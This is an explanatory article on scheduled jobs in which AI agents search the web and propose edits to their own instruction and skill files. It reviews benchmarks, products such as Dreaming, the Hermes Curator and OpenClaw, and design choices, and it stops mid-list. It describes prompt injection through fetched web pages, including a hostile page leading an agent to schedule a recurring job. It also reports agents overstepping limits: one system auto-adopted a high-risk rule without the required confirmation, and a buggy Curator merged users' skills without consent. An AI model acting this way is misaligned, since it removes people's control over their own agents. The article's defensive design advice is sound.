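# AI agents that search the web on a schedule and update their own instruction files

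## What a self-updating instruction file is

An instruction file is a text file of standing instructions that an AI agent reads before or during its work. It is often named CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or SKILL.md, and it covers things like which command runs the tests, which library to avoid and how to fill in a certain form. Normally a person writes the file and corrects it when something goes wrong. A self-updating instruction file also has a scheduled job that searches the web and other sources for changes and better practices, then drafts and proposes an edit. The job does not change the language model that reads the file.

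### Models, agents and harnesses

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. The context is whatever text or images the model receives at that moment. Training sets the numbers inside the function, called weights, and ordinary use does not change them.

An agent is a language model run in a program that lets it use tools and act over many steps. *SkVM* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent receives a task, reasons about it, calls a tool (to read a file or run a command, for example), observes the result, and reasons again until it finishes.

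The program around the model is the harness. It includes the model's tools, prompts, files, permissions and schedule; Claude Code and OpenCode are widely used examples. The word comes from the tack that ties a horse to a cart, and de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, leans on the image: the horse has the power, while the tack steers it and transmits the pull. On de Macedo's definition a harness needs four things, and a system that lacks any one of them is something else:

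- a loop of reasoning, action and observation
- an interface to tools
- management of what enters and leaves the model's context
- at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience.

A rule in an instruction file works only as far as the model follows it, whereas a permission setting can block a command regardless of what the model does.

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as Model + Harness and includes skills and their descriptions in the harness. So anyone who can write to the folder that holds the skills can change the agent without access to the model's weights.

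### How an agent loads a skill

Instruction files differ in when the agent reads them. The online guide *Agent Skills / SKILLS.md* describes CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md as always on, while the agent reads a skill only when a task calls for it. A skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file and sometimes scripts or reference documents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), which describes a loading scheme called "progressive disclosure".

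At startup, the harness places only each skill's name and description in the model's context. These take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a short word or a piece of one), according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Agent Skills*. When a task matches a description, the agent opens the full SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. It then opens attached files only if the task needs them.

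The documentation gives the example of a skill for PDF files, whose folder also holds a form-filling guide and a script. When a user asks for the text of a PDF and a summary, the agent recognises that the request matches the skill and reads SKILL.md, but does not open the guide because the task involves no form. If an agent runs an attached script, only the script's output enters the context. Loading instructions only when needed saves more tokens as the number of skills grows. In *Developer’s Guide to Building ADK Agents with Skills*, a Google tutorial, Nigam and Saboo (2026) estimate that an agent with ten skills starts each call with roughly 1,000 tokens of descriptions instead of 10,000 tokens of full instructions.

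The effect of an automatic edit depends on the stage at which the agent reads the edited text. An edit to the description changes when the agent opens the skill, so a careless one can stop the agent from using any of the file's rules, even though the rules themselves haven't changed. An edit to the body changes what the agent does after opening the skill. An edit to an attached file may have no visible effect for weeks, until a task needs that file.

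### Same weights, different behaviour

The mechanism is simple enough to write in one line:

output = model(context; weights)

The instruction file is part of the model's context, so editing it can change the model's output even though the weights stay the same. How much the output changes has to be measured.

Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*, tested a system that writes its own skill files, using five benchmarks that ranged from spreadsheet work to web search. The system starts with no skills, runs an agent on training tasks, and writes skill files based on the agent's successes and failures. Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with about nine billion weights, averaged 47.4% with its evolved skills, while Qwen-3.6-27B, three times the size, averaged 39.4% without any. Skills also transferred between models. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of interactive household tasks, the smaller model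 scored 63.4% with a skill evolved from its own runs and 70.2% with one evolved from the larger model's runs.

Those gains come from favourable conditions. The training tasks had known answers. The harness also put the full text of every skill into the prompt from the start, whereas a deployed agent that loads skills in stages can fail by not opening the right file.

A more direct way to measure the file's effect is to remove it. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), which compares five skill-updating methods, includes a condition that removes the skill document from the prompt and changes nothing else, so any difference in score is due to the document.

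An agent's instruction text is more practical to change than its model's weights. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the parts of an agent from shallowest to deepest: assets (memory, skills, tools and context), architecture, and model parameters. It argues that deeper changes can influence more decisions but are harder to attribute or reverse. An instruction file is at the shallowest level. A team can keep it in Git, which records each version of a set of files, and restore last week's version in seconds.

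### From Voyager to the systems of 2026

Agents kept what they learned outside the model before the current file formats existed. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that played the video game Minecraft using GPT-4, without any fine-tuning. The agent wrote programs for tasks such as crafting a stone shovel, and a second GPT-4 instance checked whether each task had succeeded. If it had, the program was saved in a library, and the agent could retrieve it for later tasks.

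The library helped more with hard tasks than easy ones. Voyager needed an average of 21 rounds of prompting to reach iron tools with the library and 29 without it, but the library gave no advantage for stone tools (11 rounds with it, 9 without). In a fresh world with four unfamiliar tasks, the agent succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it, so the benefit there was mostly speed. These figures are rough because each condition had only three trials. AutoGPT, a different agent that had failed all 12 attempts, completed four once it had Voyager's library, which is consistent with the portability that Tang and colleagues later found.

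Voyager's skills were code, but with the format Anthropic published on 16 October 2025, the typical skill became a page of prose that a person can read and correct. Anthropic released the format as an open standard that December, and by April 2026 more than 40 products had adopted it, according to Nigam and Saboo. Anthropic also said in its announcement that it hoped agents would one day create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. The Google tutorial already includes a skill for writing other skills, along with advice that a person should review the result.

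Research moved quickly in the same direction. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time: 2 from 2023, none from 2024, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. The search relied heavily on preprints, so the totals are a rough guide, but the increase is clear.

Newer systems revise and delete entries as well as add them. In *SkillOS* (2026), a curator model can insert, update or delete skills while the agent that uses them stays frozen. *EvolvingBrain* (October 2026) draws lessons from failed runs as well as successful ones, and checks its warnings about traps by retrying them in the environment.

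### The update loop

An update run is one scheduled execution of the job that looks for changes and proposes edits. It has five steps: gather, propose, test, approve, adopt. In its shortest form,

next file = update(current file, the agent's own experience, outside sources)

With *F* for the file, *E* for experience, *W* for outside sources and *t* for the number of the run, this becomes two lines:

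candidate = update(*F*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *W*ₜ)

*F*ₜ₊₁ = candidate, if it passes the test and wins approval; otherwise *F*ₜ

Zhou and colleagues make the same division, with one equation for proposing a new configuration of the agent and another for either adopting it or keeping the old one. The separation matters because a model can easily produce plausible edits, and most of the protection comes from deciding whether to adopt them. Li's notation adds a trigger, which is a timer for a scheduled job but can also be the end of a task, a failure or a user's edit.

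Gathering means collecting logs of recent work and pages from the web. This step exposes the agent to the job's main security problem, prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes text in the collected material for an instruction.

Next, a model drafts a candidate edit, which is a proposed change to the file. Some of the draft will come from the evidence and some from the model's prior, which is what the model would write on the topic without the expert's file. In the extreme case, called feedback-free rewriting, the model revises the file with no task result, test or judgement to guide it.

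Testing usually relies on a validation gate, a rule that adopts a candidate edit only if the agent's score on set-aside tasks meets a stated condition. In WikiSkill, the score must exceed the best so far, so a tie is rejected. Because the gate uses these scores to select edits, they are a biased measure of how good the selected edits are. An unbiased measure requires a held-out test, made of tasks used neither to write an edit nor to select it. Some methods have no gate. In the setup used in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Trace2Skill saves any revised document that is not empty and differs from the current one.

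The person or rule that approves the edit needs its provenance, the record of where an instruction came from, when, and why it was adopted. Li points out that ordinary version control shows who changed a line and when, but not which evidence justified the change. WikiSkill's harness fills some of this gap by logging every proposal, accepted or rejected, with the exact change and its validation score.

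Once an update is adopted, the agent follows the new text in its next task, and the next update run starts from that text. Over many rounds this can cause drift, a cumulative change in the file or the agent's behaviour that nobody decided on as a whole.

### Two kinds of evidence

In most research, *W* is empty. All five methods in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* update their files from records of previous task runs. Zhou and colleagues' definition of a self-evolving coding agent requires it to generate its updates from coding experience and feedback, which would exclude an agent that only copied advice from websites. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) evolves skills from background knowledge available at the start, and suggests searching for further knowledge as a promising next step. Exceptions include *OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026), which builds skills from documentation, code repositories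 and web pages. Li's survey also lists external resources as one kind of evidence that can justify a change to a library.

A record of the agent's own run shows whether a test passed or failed in the environment where the agent works, but it covers only what the agent has already encountered. A web page can contain information that is new to the agent, including a change that took effect yesterday, but it comes with no such outcome. Findings about learning from run records therefore don't automatically apply to learning from web pages. No published study seems to have run the whole loop, including web search, for months.

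### An invented example

A hypothetical company runs a service that exports customers' data to an outside storage provider. A coding agent maintains the software, using a skill whose SKILL.md file contains 40 rules. Engineers wrote some of the rules on the first day and added others after failures. Rule 12, for example, limits each batch to 500 records because larger batches once timed out. Rule 17 gives the endpoint, or web address, where the provider's servers accept requests to start an upload.

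Every Monday an update run checks the provider's documentation and a few other sites. One Monday it finds that the documentation lists a new endpoint in place of the one in rule 17. The old endpoint still works, and every export in the previous week's logs succeeded.

In the notation above, *F* is the 40-rule file, *E* is a week of successful exports and *W* is the changed page. *E* gives no reason to edit the file, so an agent that learned only from its own runs would not discover the replacement until the provider switched off the old endpoint and an export failed. *W* is a reason to edit, but it doesn't yet show that the new endpoint works with this company's account or accepts batches of 500. The smallest candidate edit replaces one address in rule 17.

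## Deciding whether a file needs automatic updating

An update run costs money and can make a file worse. Before scheduling one, a team should know how much the file helps the agent and how often its contents go out of date.

### What a good file is worth

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help by running agents on 87 tasks with and without curated skills, which contributors had prepared and reviewers had checked. The tasks come from eight fields, including natural science, finance and software engineering. Each task ends with a fixed set of programmed tests, so no model judges the result. To keep skills from giving away the answers, reviewers rejected any that contained a task's expected outputs or specific file names. The agents had to find the right skill themselves.

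The experiment covered 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, and gave each one three attempts per task under each condition. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Every configuration improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Since a strong configuration has less room to improve, Li and colleagues also report a normalised gain:

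*g* = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (100% − pass rate without)

Claude Code running Opus 4.7 went from 43.0% to 61.2%, so *g* = 18.2 / 57.0. The skills removed about 32% of its failures.

The largest gains came from skills that supplied a specific procedure. In one task, agents had to identify flood-risk stations from US river data. Without the skill, they improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With the skill, which named the probability distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods and gave the function calls to fit it, they passed 68.5% of the time. Natural science tasks gained 28.8 points on average, but software engineering tasks gained only 11.6, probably because training data already includes so much software. Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because the skill prescribed a heavy procedure where a simple one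 would have worked.

The 16.6 points are an optimistic estimate for an ordinary file. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raises the average. The benchmark's skills also scored 10.1 out of 12 on a quality scale, against an average of 6.2 for public skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that agents in such tests start with no memory of earlier work and are given the right skill, whereas a deployed agent often has such memories and must choose from whatever skills are installed.

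### Skills that agents write for themselves

On three of the configurations, Li and colleagues also tested skills that the agent wrote unaided. In one session, the agent read the task, inspected its environment and wrote skills, but did not solve the task. In a second session, the agent attempted the task with only those skills. Pass rates were 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than with no skills.

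When an automatic update has only weak evidence, the model similarly fills the file from its prior knowledge. But the drop doesn't measure how bad the text was. In 10 of 12 audited runs with the Codex and Gemini CLI harnesses, the agent never opened the skills, so their content can't have affected the outcome. In one Claude Code run, writing the skill used up the attempt.

Bad content also did some damage. One generated skill, for calculating the mass of a 3D-scanned object, included a warning that the coordinates were in millimetres. The agent ran the attached script without question and submitted a mass that was off by a factor of 1,000 under the original test. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so it is unclear whether the skill was wrong. The experiment is a good reason to test unaided drafts before using them, though its results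 are not a reliable guide to how much harm they do.

### Files that add cost but little else

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, reached a much less favourable result in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They studied always-on files such as AGENTS.md in software repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). They built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had already written such a file, and added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established set drawn from popular Python projects. Four agents worked with no file, with a file generated by the harness's setup command, or, on the 138 tasks, with the developers' file.

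| Type of file | Change in success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Generated, new benchmark | −2 points | +23% |
| Developer-written, new benchmark | +2.4 points | Higher for all four agents |

None of the three changes in success is statistically significant, but with 138 tasks and one attempt at each, the experiment could easily miss a real effect of two or three points. The developers' files beat the generated ones by about four points, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time.

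The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a Python package tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost. Overviews of the repository, which most generated files contained, did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

There is conflicting evidence on how instruction files affect agents' efficiency. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which AGENTS.md files made Codex agents more efficient, but that study did not control for how the text reached the model.

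### Why both results can be right

The two experiments gave agents different kinds of text. A SkillsBench skill describes a procedure for one class of task, often a procedure the model doesn't know. A generated AGENTS.md file covers a whole repository and mostly repeats what the agent could read there.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting the repositories' other documentation after generating the files. With nothing left to duplicate, the generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and even did better than the developers' files. (They left Claude Code out of this test to save money.)

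The choice of tasks widened the gap further. SkillsBench kept tasks on which skills helped. The AGENTS.md study chose issues that could be tested, whether or not a file would help with them, and used only Python, which models handle well. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier edition of SkillsBench in which skills raised software engineering scores by just 4.5 points, close to the 2.4-point gain from developers' files.

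An instruction file is useful only for what it adds to what the agent already knows or can look up. A team can estimate this by running its own tasks with and without the file and comparing the pass rates. With thirty tasks and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error on each rate is about nine percentage points, so a test of that size will only reveal a large effect.

If the file makes no visible difference, shortening it is a better use of time than automating its maintenance. The exception is a rule the tests don't measure, such as a naming convention, which may still be worth keeping. The comparison is worth repeating when the model changes, because a newer model may no longer need some of the rules.

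### How often people change their skills

In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) traced 84,200 skills through 750,898 commits (recorded changes) in public code repositories on GitHub. Most skills changed little after they were created, with 58.5% changing fewer than five times and 4% changing more than 20 times. These figures overstate how often a typical skill changes, because the study included only skills with more than three commits.

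Of the skills that changed most, 86.9% were packages with extra documents, scripts or resources specific to a project. Across the study, 83.1% of changes came within a week of the previous one. Huang and colleagues think developers adjust a skill quickly in response to early use and then leave it alone. But the data covered less than eight months, so they could not have included many long gaps between changes.

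A model labeled the edits to 5,628 especially active skills by what changed and why. Its labels for the reasons matched human labels 84% of the time.

- **Parts:** Workflow instructions accounted for 40.0% of the changes. Verification steps, which tell the agent how to check its work, accounted for only 4.7%, partly because just 35.2% of skills contain any.
- **Reasons:** About half of the changes (50.37%) improved a skill that already worked, for example by filling in missing detail or making the skill easier for the agent to find.

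About 18% of the edits adapted a skill to a change in its surroundings, such as a new interface or data format. A search for outside changes is most likely to prompt edits of this kind, but some of them respond to changes inside the project, which would not appear on any website.

### What happens to copied skills

Many teams start from a skill somebody else wrote. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) compared 18,463 skills from the public registry skills.sh with 23,199 skills in GitHub projects and identified 2,462 software engineering skills that projects had copied. Projects took 1,841 of them almost word for word, and 53% of the copies never changed afterwards, even though the original later changed in 40.2% of those cases.

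A low rate of edits therefore doesn't prove that a file is still correct. As *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out, a skill can go stale after a software release without producing any error. But not every change to an original matters to the people who copied it, so at most 40.2% of these copies had missed something useful.

Gao and colleagues also read the changes to 256 skills that projects appeared to have written themselves. Developers had updated 24.3% of them to reflect a rename or a switch of tools, usually within their own project, and only 3.9% to keep up with an outside release. For most skills, the project's own repository therefore looks like a better place to watch for changes than the web, though developers may have overlooked some releases.

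The same skills gained instructions 6.1 times as often as they lost them, so an automatic job that only adds text would speed up their growth. Rules on tools and scripts changed in 36.1% of the skills, and rules on dealing with the user changed in 1.2%.

### A decision rule

No experiment has compared scheduled updates with other policies, and Ding and colleagues found no benchmark that tracks a skill over several rounds of revision. The rule below is therefore an inference from the studies above. It applies to files that have already proved useful, and it depends on where changes come from and whether a test can distinguish good edits from bad ones.

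| When to update | What the instructions depend on | Can a test check an edit? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | Outside software or services that can change without the team noticing | Yes | The address of a provider's server |
| When a dependency changes | Versions, commands and paths that the team's own repository records | Usually | The command that runs the tests |
| When a person decides | Judgements about risk, permission or taste | No | When the agent must ask before deleting data |

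**Scheduled updating** suits the smallest group of rules. Rule 17 in the export skill from the earlier example is one of them, because the provider can replace its endpoint at any time without any sign in the company's repository, and a trial upload can check the new address. If the provider offers change alerts, even this rule doesn't need a schedule. If the endpoint changes twice a year, at least 50 of 52 weekly runs will have nothing to fix, but the model could still rewrite something that worked during any of them. Over many runs, these rewrites can lose useful knowledge.

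**Updating when a dependency changes** should be the default for most technical instructions. If a project has fixed its library at version 4, advice about version 5 is useless until somebody upgrades. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) describes SkillGuard, a system that extracts the assumptions a skill depends on and checks whether they still hold. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where the skill needed no repair, while simpler checks had a false-positive rate of 40%. On live skills, however, only 86% of its alarms were correct. Knowing which assumption had failed raised the success rate of a single repair attempt from 10% to 78%.

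Rule 12 of the export skill, the batch limit, belongs to this group. A new endpoint may not time out as the old one did, so the limit is worth testing again when one is introduced, but not on a Monday when nothing has changed.

**People should keep control** of rules on what the agent may do, when it must ask and which risks are acceptable. An agent can't settle these questions by reading a web page, and its task score might rise only because it had stopped asking. People should also control security rules, because a change meant to improve security may not do so. Huang and colleagues ran two security scanners on 876 commits that developers had meant as security improvements. One scanner found fewer serious warnings in 15.2% of the commits and more in 12.5%, while the other found fewer in 10.8% and more in 7.3%.

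Many files mix all three kinds of instruction. The simplest fix is to move the outside facts, such as endpoints and version limits, into a separate file and let the scheduled job propose edits only to that file. If a team can't tell which kind an instruction is, a person should maintain it until someone has written a test for it.

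## Setting the schedule and the agent's permissions

Three agent products come with scheduled jobs. Dreaming, in Anthropic's Managed Agents, and the Curator, in Nous Research's Hermes Agent, clean up what an agent has written for itself. Both work from the agent's own sessions and skills, not from the web. OpenClaw lets an owner schedule almost any prompt, including one that calls for a web search.

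| System | What starts a run | What it reads | What it may write | Must a person agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaming | A request to Anthropic's service, by hand or on a timer | One memory store and up to 100 past sessions | A new memory store | The team decides |
| Curator, default settings | Seven days since the last run and two idle hours | Records of when the agent last used each skill | The status and location of skills | No |
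| OpenClaw's default check | A 30-minute timer, once the agent is idle | The job's prompt and notes, and the main conversation | The job's notes, and whatever else the agent's tools allow | Not for the notes |

### Dreaming

An agent in Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, keeps notes between sessions in a memory store. The store works much like an instruction file, since the agent reads it and acts on it. Over many sessions, the store collects duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. According to Anthropic's *Dreams* documentation, a dream is a job in which a Claude model reads the store and the transcripts of past sessions, then writes a reorganised version as a separate store. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds patterns it found in the transcripts. The original stays unchanged, so the team can compare the two and either attach the new one to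 future sessions or delete it.

A dream usually takes a few minutes to a few hours. The team can give general guidance, such as asking the model to focus on coding style, but a request to change a particular line usually has no effect, so dreaming would be the wrong way to replace the address in rule 17 of the export skill. A dream that fails partway leaves a partly written store, so a program that attaches new stores automatically has to check first that the dream finished.

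Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced dreaming as a research preview in May 2026, and the feature is still in preview. Developers have to request access, and Anthropic may make breaking changes with a week's notice, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*. Those changes could disrupt a job meant to run unattended for months.

In the announcement, Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, reports that its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold with dreaming in its own tests. The vendor published this customer's result without describing the tasks, the starting rate or anything else that changed. The starting rate can't have been much above 17%, because six times anything higher is more than 100%, so the agents were failing most of these tasks. An agent that already completes half its tasks can at most double its rate. If one recurring obstacle caused many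 of the failures, a single note about it could account for much of the rise, and Harvey's agents did learn workarounds for particular file types.

### The Curator

Hermes Agent can save a new skill when it solves an unfamiliar problem. As skills accumulate, the Curator archives the ones the agent has stopped using. Under the defaults in Nous Research's *Curator*, a skill starts active, becomes stale after 14 days without use and moves to an archive after 30. The Curator never deletes a skill, and the user can restore an archived one with a single command. These steps don't involve a language model.

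The thresholds suit skills that are used often. A skill for a quarterly report would be archived each time before the agent needed it, unless the user had pinned it, which protects it. A model can also merge overlapping skills, but this is off by default because it typically takes 50 to 100 model calls and restructures the library.

By default, the Curator may not touch skills that a person wrote, skills that the agent wrote at a user's request, or skills that ship with Hermes. It may never touch skills from the public hub. It also skips pinned skills and any skill that a scheduled job relies on.

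These limits used to be looser. An earlier version treated every skill that hadn't shipped with Hermes or come from the hub as the agent's own, even those users had written by hand, and a model reviewed the library on every run. The Curator was supposed to wait a week after installation, but a bug made it start moments after an update, and it merged users' own skills "without consent", according to Nous Research's note on the fix. The fix delayed the first run and added a dry run, which previews changes without making them.

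A separate background review, which runs about every ten turns of the agent's work, can still rewrite any skill, including hand-written and pinned ones, unless the user turns on approval for such edits. This approval is off by default, as Use Apify's third-party guide *Hermes Learning Loop* also points out. Pinning therefore stops Hermes from archiving a skill but not from rewriting it. Hermes logs each edit so that the user can undo it individually, but the edit goes ahead even if logging fails.

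### OpenClaw's heartbeat and timed jobs

OpenClaw runs personal agents that their owners can message through chat apps. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* described the heartbeat as a regular turn for the agent, in its main conversation, to look for anything that needed attention. Owners could put a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md.

OpenClaw has since retired the heartbeat and provides a tool that converts existing heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. OpenClaw no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md when a job runs, so older guides in which an agent improves itself by editing that file are out of date. Each job now has its own schedule, prompt and notes. The scheduling tool lets an agent edit the notes of the job it is running without giving it access to other jobs.

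A new OpenClaw installation starts with one job, a general check for things that need attention. OpenClaw reviews the agent's skills in a separate weekly job that runs in its own session. An owner who wants the agent to search the web for better practices has to write a job for that.

### Set-ups that search the web

The available examples of scheduled web search come from individual developers. The blog post *i stopped chasing viral repos*, by a developer who publishes code as PalmDr, describes a weekly cycle for Claude Code. On Mondays, five agents search GitHub, Hacker News and Reddit for new practices. On Fridays, another job reads announcements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On Wednesdays, six agents search the past week's sessions for recurring failures, and models from three companies debate the proposed edits. The system adopts the edits it classifies as low-risk and leaves the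 rest for the developer.

PalmDr's instructions forbid the agent from changing its "execution style" without confirmation. But according to the log in the post, the system automatically adopted a rule telling the agent to keep working after each subtask, even though one of the models had given the rule a risk score of 9. The logged reason was that the user wanted it.

Chaddacus's *ecosystem-update* skill sets stricter limits. It runs every morning at eight, reads the agent's current configuration and fetches pages from a list of sites the user has chosen. A model scores each new idea from 1 to 3 for impact and for effort. The agent makes the change if the impact score is at least twice the effort score and one sentence is enough to explain why the current set-up doesn't already do the job. It backs up the affected files first. It may not edit CLAUDE.md, create new files or rewrite the body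 of a skill.

Those limits don't cover some sensitive text. By default, the job can edit the settings file, which holds the agent's permissions and its hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically). It can also add to a skill's header, which affects when the agent opens the skill. A job that reads the open web shouldn't be able to change either without review.

Neither project shows that its edits helped. PalmDr has no controlled comparison and isn't sure whether the improvements build up over months or only seem to. Chaddacus reports more than 47 daily runs in a row, but that is evidence only that the schedule is reliable. After each edit, the job checks only that the file is still valid.

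### When to run

A fixed interval is the simplest choice, and weekly runs are common. The Curator, OpenClaw's skill review and PalmDr's jobs all run weekly, though none of these projects gives evidence that a week works better than a month. If an outside change can come at any time, a regular run finds it after half an interval on average and a full interval at worst. If the provider in the export example keeps its old endpoint working for 90 days, a monthly run would leave at least two months to test the new one.

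Alternatively, a change can trigger the run. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes a short script that runs on a timer, compares its result with the previous one, and starts the agent only if they differ. The script can run as often as every 30 seconds, and each check can last up to 30 seconds and make up to five tool calls. For rule 17, a script could fetch the provider's documentation every day and compare only the endpoint's address, so a new date at the foot of the page wouldn't start the agent. This would avoid nearly all the weekly runs that have nothing to fix.

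But a script checks only what someone thought to include, so it won't discover a new practice on an unfamiliar site. It can also break without anyone noticing, because a failed check may look the same as an unchanged page. OpenClaw advises owners to write scripts that report failures as well as changes. Timed jobs can also stop reporting, because OpenClaw's scheduler works only while its host program is running, as *How automations work* explains. Chaddacus's job filters out any item whose title it has already reported, which keeps the daily report short but could hide a second change to the same endpoint.

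A sensible setup for most teams would be a script for each outside fact they know they depend on, plus an occasional broad search. Both should wait until the agent is idle, as the Curator and OpenClaw's default check do. An agent opens skill files as it needs them, so a mid-task edit could leave it following parts of both the old and new versions.

### Which agent makes the edits

The working agent has seen its failures in full, which is a reason to let it edit its own instructions. But it also has all the access its work requires, which in the export example includes customers' data. A prompt injection on a web page could therefore do far more harm through it than through a separate updating agent, which needs only the web, the logs and a draft of the file. Warp, which makes tools for software developers, runs its improver as a separate scheduled agent, according to Anthropic's *How Warp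 builds self-improving agents on Claude*.

Running a review in a separate agent helps protect the instruction files only if that agent also has different permissions. Hermes runs its background review in a separate copy of the agent, which keeps the review out of the user's conversation, but that copy can still rewrite any skill.

A separate agent can use a different model. Hermes lets users assign the Curator's merging step to a cheaper one, though Use Apify's guide warns that small local models are more likely to misjudge what they have learned. A bad edit can affect every later task that uses the file, so using a cheaper model to write it is probably not worth the savings.

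The updating agent also shouldn't control its own schedule. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* classifies the scheduling tool as sensitive because the jobs it creates keep running after the conversation ends. If a hostile page fooled the agent once, the agent could use that tool to create a job that runs every day.

### What the job may write

Write access to all skills lets a job merge duplicates and correct a fact everywhere it appears. It also lets one bad run damage the whole library, as the early Curator did for some Hermes users. Access to a single file limits the damage, and it is enough if the team keeps outside facts in a separate file.

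The job can edit a staging copy while the working agent keeps using the original until the change passes a test or a person approves it. Dreaming allows this, and a team that keeps its files in Git can do the same with a separate branch. But proposed changes can pile up, and if nobody deals with them, the original goes out of date. Starting with a staging copy of a single file is safest and keeps the queue short.

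The harness should enforce whatever limits the team chooses. PalmDr's guardrails are sentences in CLAUDE.md, and Chaddacus's limits are settings that the skill instructs the model to follow, so both work only if the model follows them.

For the export skill, the updating agent could read the provider's documentation and a copy of the logs with customers' details removed. It could write only to a draft of the endpoint file, so it would not be able to change the permission settings, the schedule or the tests used to check its edits.

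### Limits on cost and edits

The price of a dream is fairly predictable because it rises roughly in line with the number and length of the sessions it reads. Anthropic recommends starting with a small batch. Testing can cost much more. If each candidate edit has to go through 30 tasks, testing five edits separately takes 150 agent runs.

Capping the number of edits per run saves money and makes a bad result easier to trace. If a job changes five rules at once and the success rate falls, the team doesn't know which rule to restore. Chaddacus's job has no cap and makes every change that qualifies. One edit per run is a reasonable starting point, although a weekly job could still replace all 40 rules of the export skill in less than a year.

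A time limit stops an unproductive search. *Building a Self-Improving Agent*, a blog post written in the voice of an autonomous agent, allows at most an hour for finding new tools in each six-hour cycle. The post has no measurements to support that number, but some limit is necessary because an agent can always find another page to read. A run that reaches its limit should stop without changing the live file.

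The update prompt should also let the agent finish without proposing a change, because an agent told to improve the file every week will probably propose something whether or not the file needs it. OpenClaw's jobs, for example, can record that nothing has changed and end without sending a message.

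## Finding new practices on the web and checking them

The pages that an update run collects contain three kinds of claim: documented changes, measured results and opinions about good practice. One page often mixes them. For example, a release note might announce a new endpoint, report that uploads are 30% faster and recommend bigger batches. The agent should separate these claims first, because each kind can be checked in a different way.

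| Kind of find | Example | Check | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented change | A provider's release note gives a new endpoint | Confirm it on the provider's own site, compare versions, then try it | Correcting the fact in the file |
| Measured result | A developer reports that a new upload method halves the failure rate | Repeat the measurement on the team's own tasks | An edit, if the gain reappears |
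| Opinion | A blog post recommends very large batches | Find out where the advice applies and whether other sources contradict it | A labelled example, an experiment or a question for a person |

A documented change is the easiest to check because the organisation that publishes it usually controls what it describes. If a storage provider's site lists a new endpoint, the endpoint almost certainly exists. It may not work with an older software version or a different type of account, so the agent still needs to test it.

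A measured result depends on the model, the harness, the tasks and the baseline for comparison. If a page leaves these out, the team can't reproduce the result, and the agent should treat the number as an opinion.

Opinions are harder to check, because no single trial can show that a practice is good in general, and ten blog posts that agree may all have copied the same one. But an agent can check how widely the advice applies, and *SkillAlchemy* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for doing so. Advice becomes a general instruction only if sources support every part of it, no source contradicts it under the same conditions, and it either holds in several different situations or comes from a source that explicitly says it applies broadly. Advice with support from only one situation stays in the skill as an example of that situation, and everything else is left out.

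A blogger might recommend batches of 5,000 records after trying them on a dedicated server. Under this rule, that advice is at most an example for teams with dedicated servers, so it gives the company with the export skill no reason to raise the 500-record limit in rule 12.

SkillAlchemy, the system that uses this rule, passed 55.8% of runs on SkillsBench, about the same as human-written skills (54.4%). Removing the rule lowered its score in all three fields where Wang and colleagues tested the change.

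### Whether web access helps

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of web access alone. They had the skill-writing tools published by Anthropic and OpenAI each write skills for the same tasks, with and without web access, and gave the skills to the same agents. Agents using skills written without the web did 1.4 percentage points worse than agents with no skill, while those using skills written with web access did 5.5 points better.

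The web therefore supplied useful information that the models lacked, but skills written with web access still scored 12 to 14 points below human-written ones.

### OpenSkill, step by step

OpenSkill, the system that Yan and colleagues built in June 2026, uses the web both to find what to put in a skill and to find facts to test it against. It starts with a task and no skill, and works in five steps.

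1. **Retrieve knowledge.** A model reads the task and a preview of its files, then writes a research question about the software involved, including working examples and common pitfalls. Google's Deep Research agent searches the web and returns a document with its sources. Another model uses the document to plan between one and four skills.
2. **Retrieve facts for testing.** A separate search looks for things a program can check, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or the known output for a particular input. The prompt includes the start of the earlier document and asks for facts that aren't already in it.
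3. **Draft the skills.** The agent writes the skills and uses them to attempt the task.
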